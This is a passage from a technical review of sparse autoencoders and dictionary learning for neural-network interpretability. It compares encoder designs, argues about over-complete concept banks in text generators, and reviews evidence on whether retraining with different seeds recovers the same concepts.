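A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder cannot produce the right codes even for the six activations from the comparison of older methods, although the dictionary is correct and K-SVD finds those codes. Each latent is active on one side of a straight line and inactive on the other. A latent for "French law" must be active at both examples of that concept, (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41), so it must also be active at (1, 1), which lies between them. But it must be inactive at the strong examples of "French" and "law", (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it must also be inactive at (1, 1), which is halfway between those two. No weights, bias or threshold can satisfy both requirements.

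TopK with k = 1 gets all six right when the atoms serve as encoder weights, because it keeps only the largest pre-activation. At (2, 0), the pre-activation is 2 for "French" and 1.41 for "French law", so only "French" fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK SAEs can also isolate concepts that differ in angle, but using them assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. The activation function therefore affects which concepts end up in the bank, as well as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations.

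TopK has trouble when a code needs overlapping atoms. For the activation (1, 0.6) and k = 2, the pre-activations are 1, 0.6 and 1.13, so the code contains 1 of "French" and 1.13 of "French law". The reconstruction is (1.8, 0.8), with an error of 0.82. Orthogonal matching pursuit rebuilt this activation exactly with the same two atoms. Training can adjust the encoder weights to reduce this double counting, but an adjustment that helps one combination of concepts can harm another.

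O'Neill and colleagues proved that some gap is unavoidable if the encoder must handle every possible sparse code with at least two active atoms. The m pre-activations are linear functions of only d numbers, so they fill at most d dimensions of the m-dimensional space of codes, and a simple non-linear step cannot recover every code from them. The gap remains even when signal recovery theory guarantees that a search would find the true code. But a real network produces only some of the possible codes, and an SAE may do well on those, so the size of the gap in practice has to be measured experimentally.

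On artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, the gap was substantial. Each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, and the codes from iterative sparse coding matched the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's codes did. The results on GPT-2 Small were less clear:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active latents | Median interpretability score |
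|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The score measures how well a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which tokens activate it. Sparse coding had a larger error here, but it also used far fewer atoms, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better. O'Neill and colleagues suspected they had tuned sparse coding poorly. They could not explain why the extra hidden layer helped interpretability so much, and they did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

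Some researchers prefer a simple encoder because a more powerful one might extract features that the network itself does not use. O'Neill and colleagues thought this too restrictive, since a transformer computes its activations through many non-linear steps. But their interpretability scores can't show whether the network uses the extracted features, because a latent can be easy to describe without affecting the network's behaviour.

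### Encoding in several steps

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reduced the gap by building a search into the encoder. Its matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, runs a set number of rounds of plain matching pursuit, without the joint refit. Each round acts as a layer of the network, so gradient descent can still train the dictionary. The atoms also serve as the encoder weights, which roughly halves the number of parameters.

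On (1, 0.6), two rounds leave an error of 0.2, compared with 0.82 for TopK. The improvement comes from subtracting each atom's contribution before picking the next. TopK compares every atom with the original activation, so two similar atoms both score highly and the code counts their shared content twice. A one-step SAE can avoid this by learning nearly perpendicular atoms, and Costa and colleagues found that one-step SAEs tend to do so. In an MP-SAE, what remains of the activation after each round is perpendicular to the atom just used, so a similar atom no longer matches it well. The dictionary can therefore contain concepts that overlap as much as "French" and "French law" do.

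The researchers first compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE had the smallest error at every sparsity level they tried. With ten active atoms per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. In early rounds it tended to pick atoms that looked like whole digits, and in later rounds it added pen strokes. The atoms in its dictionary overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it used together for one image overlapped less.

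A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), extends the comparison to four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, using dictionaries with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. MP-SAE again explained more of the variance at the same sparsity. Adding rounds after training also kept reducing the error, because a round can never increase it. With TopK SAEs, activating more latents sometimes increased the error.

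The paper also describes a test with known concepts, because lower error does not show that the atoms are the right ones. The test used artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which each had three specific concepts under them. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the specific concepts with their general ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which is designed for such hierarchies, separated the levels but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations within them when concepts on the same level overlapped little or moderately, but no method did when they overlapped strongly.

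MP-SAE suits concepts that build on one another, but the paper does not present it as a better SAE for every purpose. Its search is still greedy, and the evidence comes mostly from images, with only preliminary results for very small language models trained on children's stories. The rounds must run one after another, and in a plain implementation each takes about as much computation as the whole encoder of an ordinary SAE.

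### Training on billions of activations

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. The one-step encoder is a large part of why training at this scale is possible. Costa and colleagues identify the repeated search for codes as a key bottleneck in classical dictionary learning, since the search must restart whenever the dictionary changes. An SAE instead encodes each activation with one matrix multiplication, and each gradient step updates both the encoder and the dictionary.

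SAEs also need less storage than standard K-SVD. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that a language model can generate activations while the SAE trains on them, so the researcher can discard each batch after use. Standard K-SVD updates an atom from all the activations that use it, so it must keep the whole dataset available. At two bytes per number, a billion activations from Llama-3-8B take up about eight terabytes.

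Updating the atoms one at a time is slow too. *CoSpaDi* (2025) used K-SVD to compress the weights of a language model with about a billion parameters, and these updates took longer than the search for codes. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) says K-SVD often requires too much computation to be practical for language-model activations. The faster version by Valentin and colleagues weakens this objection, but the GPT-4 SAE's training set was thousands of times larger than their datasets.

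Training does not necessarily require perfect codes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites theoretical work showing that the approximate codes from a single ReLU or thresholding layer can be good enough to learn a dictionary. An analyst could then keep the dictionary, discard the encoder, and search for better codes only for the activations that need explaining. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on their artificial data. When they supplied the true dictionary, the search gave more accurate codes than either type of encoder. When they used a dictionary learned by the SAE, the codes were about as accurate as those from the SAE's own encoder.

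## Why would explaining a generative model take more concepts than dimensions?

*ConSim* (Poché et al.) states that explaining generation takes an over-complete bank, but gives no argument. The natural argument starts from a network's last layer, where classifiers and text generators differ most. It explains why a generator may need a large bank, but not why the bank would need more than d atoms.

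### What the last layer depends on

Many classifiers end in a linear layer, called the head, that computes one score per class:

s = Ux + a

Here x is the activation, U is a matrix with one row for each of the C classes, and a is a list of C offsets. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores, and C − 1 differences determine all the others. The prediction therefore depends on at most C − 1 directions of the activation.

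One of the *ConSim* datasets contains short biographies of people in ten occupations. The predictions of a linear head for it depend on at most nine directions, so in a 768-dimensional space the activation can move along 759 other directions without changing any prediction. For film reviews with two classes, the prediction depends on a single direction. This limit applies only to the layer just before the head, where Poché and colleagues took their activations. At earlier layers, predictions can depend on more directions because the steps that follow are non-linear.

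A text generator also ends in a linear layer, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, and Llama-3-8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Because there are more scores than dimensions, the output can depend on all d directions. A classifier makes the same kind of choice for every input, so a few concepts can be enough to explain it, but a text generator's output depends on different directions at different points in a text. For example, choosing between "is" and "are" may depend on whether the subject is plural, while choosing between "Paris" and "London" may depend on which country the text is about.

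This is a good reason to expect a generator's bank to be larger, but it justifies only up to d atoms, which PCA and ICA can also provide.

Even for a classifier, the number of directions doesn't determine how many concepts are useful. Poché and colleagues tried banks of 3 to 500 concepts and found that the best size was often very high. They attributed this to their experiment's filter, which showed only the most important concepts to the language model predicting the classifier's outputs. With ten classes, a bank of 500 concepts can influence a linear head only through nine dimensions. The bank is heavily over-complete relative to those nine dimensions, but it may still be easier to understand than a bank of nine concepts.

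A generator's output layer already has more nameable directions than dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 50,257 tokens has its own row in U, so there are about 65 directions per dimension, and each can be named after its token. These rows are not a concept bank, however, because every activation gives every token a score, so the scores are not sparse, and because a concept such as "plural" raises the scores of many tokens together.

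### Shorter codes, not better reconstruction

A complete dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, while over-complete SAEs do much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The extra atoms shorten the codes. Suppose a layer represents 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions, and a given token involves 20 of them. With one atom per concept, the code has 20 non-zero coefficients, each for a named concept. With only 768 atoms, at least 3,328 concepts have no atom of their own, and a concept whose direction has no special relation to the atoms needs all 768 coefficients. The reconstruction is still exact, but the coefficients no longer directly identify the 20 concepts.

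A short code is not necessarily a good one. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with one atom for each possible activation. No two different texts would need to share an atom, so the bank would have no structure. At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of active latents approaches d.

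A useful bank lies between these extremes: each code uses few atoms, and each atom recurs across many texts. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. They base the case for such a bank on the familiar assumption that any one text contains only a few of a dataset's concepts.

### Room for extra concepts

Superposition requires nearly perpendicular directions, and random directions come close. The overlap (inner product) of two random unit vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.04 in 768 dimensions. 4,096 random vectors form about 8.4 million pairs, and the most extreme overlap among them is typically about 0.2 in absolute value, a little over five standard deviations from zero. By comparison, the atoms for "French" and "French law" in the earlier example have an overlap of 0.71.

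Small overlaps add up when several concepts are active together. Suppose that k concepts are active at strength 1, and that an analyst measures each concept by the inner product of the activation with its direction. For an inactive concept the result should be zero, but it is the sum of k overlaps, which has a standard deviation of √(k/d). If the analyst counts a concept as present whenever the result exceeds 0.5, a bank of 4,096 random directions gives roughly these results:

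| Active concepts | Standard deviation of the interference | False alarms per activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 330 |

This is the simplest way to read the concepts, and a search such as matching pursuit can do better. But in general, the space can hold thousands of extra concepts as long as few of them are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore expects rare features to share dimensions, while common or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

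The calculation shows that a network has room for the concepts, but not that it has learned them. Costa and colleagues assume that the possible concepts far outnumber the dimensions. But a ten-class classifier with 768 dimensions has just as much room, and would benefit less from learning so many concepts. A text generator would benefit more, because information about thousands of people, places and programming commands improves its predictions, even though each comes up rarely. Experiments are needed to test whether it stores them as separate directions.

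### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to survey the concepts in a large text generator, trained three ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, leaving about 1, 2.7 and 12 million in use.

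The researchers tested whether a concept had its own latent by giving the model a short text, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what activated each latent, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept.

Larger SAEs covered more concepts, but even the largest left many out. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE.

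Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often it occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest SAE, that frequency was a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion living latents to have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

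The training loss could explain this pattern. An atom reduces the loss only when its concept occurs, so an SAE with a limited number of atoms achieves the lowest loss when they represent the most common concepts. Templeton and colleagues suggested a link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, a bank with ten times as many atoms can represent concepts that are about one-tenth as common.

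Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company knows how over-complete these banks were. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, assumed the same width as GPT-3, about 12,000 dimensions, and calculated 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension for the three SAEs. On that guess, the largest SAE had about 1,000 living latents per dimension. Even if only one in a hundred of those stood for a distinct concept, there would be ten times as many concepts as dimensions.

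A concept bank can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City. Any bank of realistic size, even a very over-complete one, will represent its rarest concepts this way.

### Error against dictionary size

Gao and colleagues, also in 2024, measured how reconstruction error changes with the size of the bank. They trained TopK SAEs with n latents, k of them active at a time, on GPT-4 activations. In the notation of *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a later study of such scaling laws, their fitted formula is

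L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the bank grows, and shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second is a floor, the error that remains at a given k however many latents the SAE has. The coefficients that Gao and colleagues published give these errors:

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
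|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In this formula, the error falls more and more slowly as n grows, with no abrupt change at n = d or at any other size that might represent the number of concepts in GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also warned against comparing errors across sizes, because having more latents to choose from makes a low error easier to achieve whether or not the latents are good.

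They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error with 32 active. This fits the idea that more capable generators hold more concepts, but larger models usually also have wider activations, which alone could make reconstruction with 32 latents harder. *The Geometric Wall* adds that the formula comes from a single layer, so the floor may differ in other layers.

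### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Concept-matching tests are biased towards large banks. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, and for each one found the single latent in a GPT-2 Small SAE that best predicted the answer. SAEs with more latents generally scored better, but partly by luck, because a larger bank offers more candidates for the best match.

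*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measures this effect on image models by matching latents to annotations such as the colour of a bird's underparts. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the bank grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. With this baseline subtracted, the scores of TopK SAEs still improved up to 2,048 latents, but those of BatchTopK SAEs peaked at 512. Image models commonly have between 512 and about 1,000 dimensions, so a bank of 512 latents is barely over-complete, if at all. Luck is less of a concern for the Claude 3 Sonnet results, because Templeton and colleagues examined only five latents per concept at every bank size and required a specific description.

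Rocchi and colleagues also found diminishing returns on image models. They compared the atoms of TopK SAEs with the concepts of networks trained on a predefined concept list. Larger banks covered more of the list up to a certain number of atoms per dimension. Beyond that, coverage levelled off, and the atoms' directions matched the listed concepts' less and less closely. Coverage of any fixed list would eventually level off, so the result doesn't show how many unlisted concepts the networks hold.

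Adding atoms does not guarantee finer concepts either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAEs with ConSDL, a method based on sparse coding, at different bank sizes. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, ConSDL had one plant atom at four atoms per dimension and several at sixteen, including ones for species, cultivation and flowers. A ReLU SAE kept nearly the same plant atom at both sizes. In an image model, the SAEs' golden retriever atoms also hardly changed between bank sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 for the ReLU SAE and 0.98 for the TopK SAE.

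These are selected examples, and Templeton and colleagues' ReLU SAEs behaved differently. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Still, the examples suggest that how fine the concepts are depends on the training method as well as the number of atoms. None of the three recent studies tested a large text generator, so the survey of Claude 3 Sonnet remains the most relevant evidence.

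### The giraffe objection

All these counts assume that an atom with a clear name corresponds to something the network uses. A commenter in a forum discussion of SAEs described a hypothetical network where this assumption would fail. The network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers. These later layers have no separate variable for giraffes, because a giraffe is one setting of the fifty numbers.

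An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The bank would be over-complete, with easily named atoms and short codes. But the fifty numbers explain the drawing better. Setting them to suit a unicorn will make the network draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. Someone who had only a list of familiar animals would have no reason to expect this. Sparsity makes the fifty numbers harder to find, because every animal uses nearly all of them.

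The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't resolve this objection. If atoms only described clusters in the data, they would still appear in order of frequency. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's own training data, so they could not tell which dataset determined the concepts they found. Steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations along an atom, would not resolve it either. Adding the "giraffe" atom would change furriness, size and tail length together, so the network would draw a giraffe even if it had no separate concept of one.

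Another participant replied that language models differ from the animal-drawing network because they perform a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. If a model performs 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each, it needs 50,000 variables, far more than it has dimensions, but it uses only about fifty on any one input. An over-complete bank with one atom per variable would describe this model correctly.

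An SAE might find those variables because it has a limited number of atoms. If it uses 1,000 of them for individual animals, it has fewer left for the other tasks, so using fifty for the animals' properties may be better. This pressure weakens as the bank grows, so the largest banks, which cover the most concepts, are also the most likely to represent individual animals instead of the variables that produce them.

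A participant also reported a partial test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. If SAE latents only reflected the data, an SAE should find equally good ones in a network with random weights, but those it found were worse. Most were active on more than 10% of tokens without an obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word. So the latents of a trained network depend on what it has learned. But the animal-drawing network would pass this test too, since its first thirty layers have to learn to sort requests by animal.

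The reply makes over-completeness plausible for language models. Evidence for it would have to come from testing whether a bank's atoms predict how the model handles combinations missing from the training data, like the unicorn.

### A text generator explained with 20 concepts

*INTERPRETO*, also by Poché and colleagues on the *ConSim* team, gives an example of a concept bank with far fewer concepts than dimensions. It applies semi-NMF to Qwen3-0.6B, a small text generator with 1,024-dimensional activations. The program collects an activation for every token in 100 news texts and learns 20 atoms, where a complete bank would have about fifty times as many. It then uses another language model to label the atoms. The whole process takes under three minutes on a consumer graphics card.

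The concepts are coarse. Of the ten labels Poché and colleagues print, five refer to names: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Only "Market Focus" refers to a subject. The bank may be too small to separate finer concepts, but the labelling could also be the problem, since Poché and colleagues warn that labels can be vague and redundant. They report no test of how well the 20 concepts explain the model's output, so the example shows only that the method runs on a generator.

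Whether explaining a generator takes an over-complete bank depends on the analyst's goal. Rebuilding activations never requires one, and a question about a single known concept may need only one direction. Other questions are open-ended, such as the one Peng and colleagues cite about which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The analyst cannot list the candidates in advance, so the bank has to cover any concept that might come up.

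If the layer stores more than d concepts and each gets its own atom, the bank needs more than d atoms, so it must be over-complete. The claim in *ConSim* holds in this sense. Large language models probably do store more than d concepts, given how much rare knowledge they can produce, but no experiment described here has counted the variables that such a model itself uses.

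## Do two training runs find the same concepts?

*ConSim* called SAEs fragile, and one way to test that is to train the same SAE twice with different random seeds. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines the initial weights and usually the order of the activations. The SAE loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve, so the two runs can end at different dictionaries. A latent labelled "French law" in one run might then be missing from the next, which would need new labels.

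### Measuring agreement

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 of one run may correspond to latent 3,000 of another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers first pair the atoms by cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity without trying every pairing.

Suppose the first run learned the familiar atoms for "French", "French law" and "law", which lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in the plane. The second run learned atoms A, B and C at 5, 20 and 60 degrees. The cosine similarities are:

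| First run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| French law | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| law | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

Taking the best available pair each time would match "French" with A and "French law" with C. That leaves "law" with B, a similarity of only 0.34, and the three similarities sum to 2.30. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches "French law" with B, which is slightly worse than C, and "law" with C. The sum rises to 2.77, an average of 0.92.

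A quicker measure matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if another atom is already matched to it. Here "French law" and "law" are both matched to C, and the average is 0.94. The nearest-neighbour average can never be lower than the Hungarian one, and it can hide a missing concept because several atoms can share the same match.

High cosine similarities are common by chance in two dimensions, where directions have little room to differ. In 768 dimensions, a random atom's nearest neighbour among 4,096 other random atoms has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, so an average of 0.8 is far above chance.

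A third measure compares the codes that two runs produce for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues pair the latents of the two runs, then divide the number of pairs active in both codes by the number active in at least one. If each run activates 40 latents and 20 pairs are active in both, 60 pairs are active in at least one and the overlap is 20/60, or about 0.33.

### What reruns find

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, once by their atoms and once by their encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same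 partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low, so many latents had either a close counterpart or none. The researchers called latents without a counterpart orphans. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and found that about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Pooling a few runs is therefore unlikely to give a complete list of concepts.

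Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M's layer 8 activations, using 500 million tokens and three seeds per setting. Their measure was the average cosine after Hungarian matching, ignoring signs, and TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent was active:

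| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similar atoms also had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both atoms in each pair and rate how alike the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3. Those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

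The two figures, 42% and 0.80, are closer than they look. The first is the share of latents that pass a strict test on two sets of weights, while the second is an average over all atoms. Paulo and Belrose also used twice as many latents and a different part of the network. By either measure, a rerun keeps much of the concept bank but also replaces much of it.

### Is TopK more or less stable than L1 training?

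The two studies disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more consistent between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that among SAEs trained on GPT-2, those with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of the seven designs they trained, ahead of the standard ReLU SAE with its L1 penalty.

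Song and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this. Under three conditions, a theorem from dictionary learning guarantees that two dictionaries are the same, apart from the order and scale of their atoms. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data exactly using codes with at most k non-zero coefficients, no two such codes may give the same reconstruction (the spark condition), and the data must cover enough combinations of concepts. TopK enforces the limit of k directly, whereas an L1 penalty only encourages sparse codes. On artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three active at a time, the atoms of TopK SAEs matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard SAE.

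The theorem gives less support in practice, because its guarantee uses k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. That is 940,800 examples for the toy problem, which had only 50,000, and an astronomical number for a real bank. TopK SAEs also never reconstruct a language model's activations exactly.

Dead latents may explain part of the conflict. They match nothing in another run, so a design with more of them scores lower. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose suggested this explanation in the public discussion of their own paper. In Song and colleagues' data, the standard SAE had more latents that were hardly ever active, and these lowered its average.

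Training runs can also differ when they have no dead latents. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,000 latents, none of them dead, on the image model DINOv2. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and 0.54 for TopK SAEs.

The choice of settings also matters. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement, so they compared the designs at their best. The studies also differ in network, layer, number of latents and amount of training. Two of the three studies favour L1. Fel and colleagues compared the designs on four image models, at five levels of sparsity each. The two studies of language models disagree, so the question remains open for language models.

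### The same atoms can give different codes

Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still explain an input differently. If both learn the same three atoms in the plane, one encoder might represent (1, 1) as "French" plus "law" and the other as "French law" alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the codes share no active latents.

Nelson and colleagues turned this observation into an impossibility theorem. It says that there is a dictionary D, with atoms of unit length, for which no encoder is the only good one. Take any continuous encoder f that activates at most k latents and satisfies

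‖D f(x) − x‖ ≤ ε

for the activations in the data. Provided the activations involve the ambiguous atoms, there is a second continuous encoder f′ that meets the same limits on error and sparsity but activates different latents on some of the inputs. The proof puts two pairs of atoms in the same plane. Anything that one pair can rebuild, the other can rebuild too, so an encoder can use either.

The theorem shows that a stable dictionary is not always enough to make an SAE stable. This is weaker than the paper's summary that SAEs are "highly unstable". The theorem's dictionary is artificial because all its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions, which would not be true of any useful bank for a language model. The theorem also shows only that different encoders could exist, and training might still find the same one every time.

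What rules out such ambiguity is a condition on the dictionary called the restricted isometry property. For some δ between 0 and 1, every code z with few non-zero coefficients must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition requires that multiplying a sparse code by the dictionary roughly preserves the code's length, as it would if the atoms in use were perpendicular. If two codes for the same activation each have at most k non-zero coefficients, their difference has at most 2k. If both codes also rebuild the activation exactly, multiplying their difference by the dictionary gives zero. When the condition holds for codes with up to 2k non-zero coefficients, this can happen only if the difference is itself zero, so the two codes are the same.

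The three atoms in the plane fail this test. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) differ by (1, 1, −√2), which has a squared length of 4, but the dictionary maps this difference to the zero vector.

The condition also applies when reconstruction is imperfect. If two encoders share a dictionary and each reconstructs an input with error at most ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε and their codes by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). Small errors therefore imply similar codes, unless δ is close to 1.

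Nobody can check the condition on a real bank, because 4,096 atoms with k = 40 give roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the sets that occur in practice, each made up of the atoms that two observed codes use between them. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this weaker condition and reconstruct well, and the data contain varied enough combinations of concepts, then both their dictionaries and their codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, they translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, found that one assumption was too weak, and repaired the proof with a stronger one.

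Their own measurements are far from that limit. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on 512 million activations from Pythia-160M. The matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, consistent with Song and colleagues' result, but the overlap between active latents was only 0.40. This means that for a typical activation, about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had active counterparts in the other. An analyst who used the codes to explain a text would get a substantially different list of concepts after retraining.

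### Three repairs and their results

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more consistent by adding three changes, one on top of another:

1. Signed coefficients. TopK codes are usually non-negative, so a dictionary may need one atom for a direction and another for its opposite. The modified SAE keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, so one atom can do both jobs.
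2. A penalty for breaking the isometry condition. During training, it pushes atoms that compete to explain the same activation towards being perpendicular.
3. A multi-step encoder. Over five steps, it feeds the current code back through a learned matrix and picks the k largest coefficients again, which makes it closer to a real search.

The researchers tested each version on artificial data with 4,096 known random atoms and on Pythia-160M. "Cosine" below refers to matched atoms and "overlap" to active latents:

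| SAE | Artificial: cosine | Artificial: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With signed coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, signed coefficients fixed most of the dictionary. This is unsurprising, since the artificial codes contained negative numbers, which a TopK code cannot express. The remaining problem was the encoder. Replacing it with orthogonal matching pursuit, using the dictionaries from the second row, raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91. The multi-step encoder then removed nearly all disagreement.

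On Pythia, the multi-step encoder had the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. Using signed coefficients alone gave the most agreement, with slightly more error. Orthogonal matching pursuit also lowered agreement, with an overlap of 0.40 on those dictionaries compared with 0.63 for the ordinary encoder. The penalty raised the overlap for orthogonal matching pursuit to 0.47 but lowered the ordinary encoder's to 0.53. Results on DINOv2 were similar, except that the penalty raised the overlap for both.

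Overlap may exaggerate how much the codes disagree, because it counts a tiny coefficient as much as a large one. Nelson and colleagues also measured the distance between matched codes relative to their length. The multi-step version still had a smaller distance (0.30) than plain TopK (0.49), though signed coefficients alone gave an even smaller one (0.21). So the disagreements in the multi-step version seem to involve mostly small coefficients.

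Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to the optimisation. They argue that the multi-step encoder must be flexible enough because it can reach a lower error, so the runs must be settling on different solutions. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Another possible cause is that real activations have no single sparse description for the runs to converge on, whereas the artificial data were built to have one. A fix that works on artificial data therefore needs a separate test on a real network.

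### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues constrain the atoms instead. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions that no activation comes near. Their archetypal SAE builds every atom as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the atoms stay inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations.

Learning a weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the weights apply instead to the 32,000 k-means centres mentioned earlier, c₁, c₂ and so on. In the relaxed version of the method, atom j is

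d_j = w_j1 c₁ + w_j2 c₂ + … + λ_j

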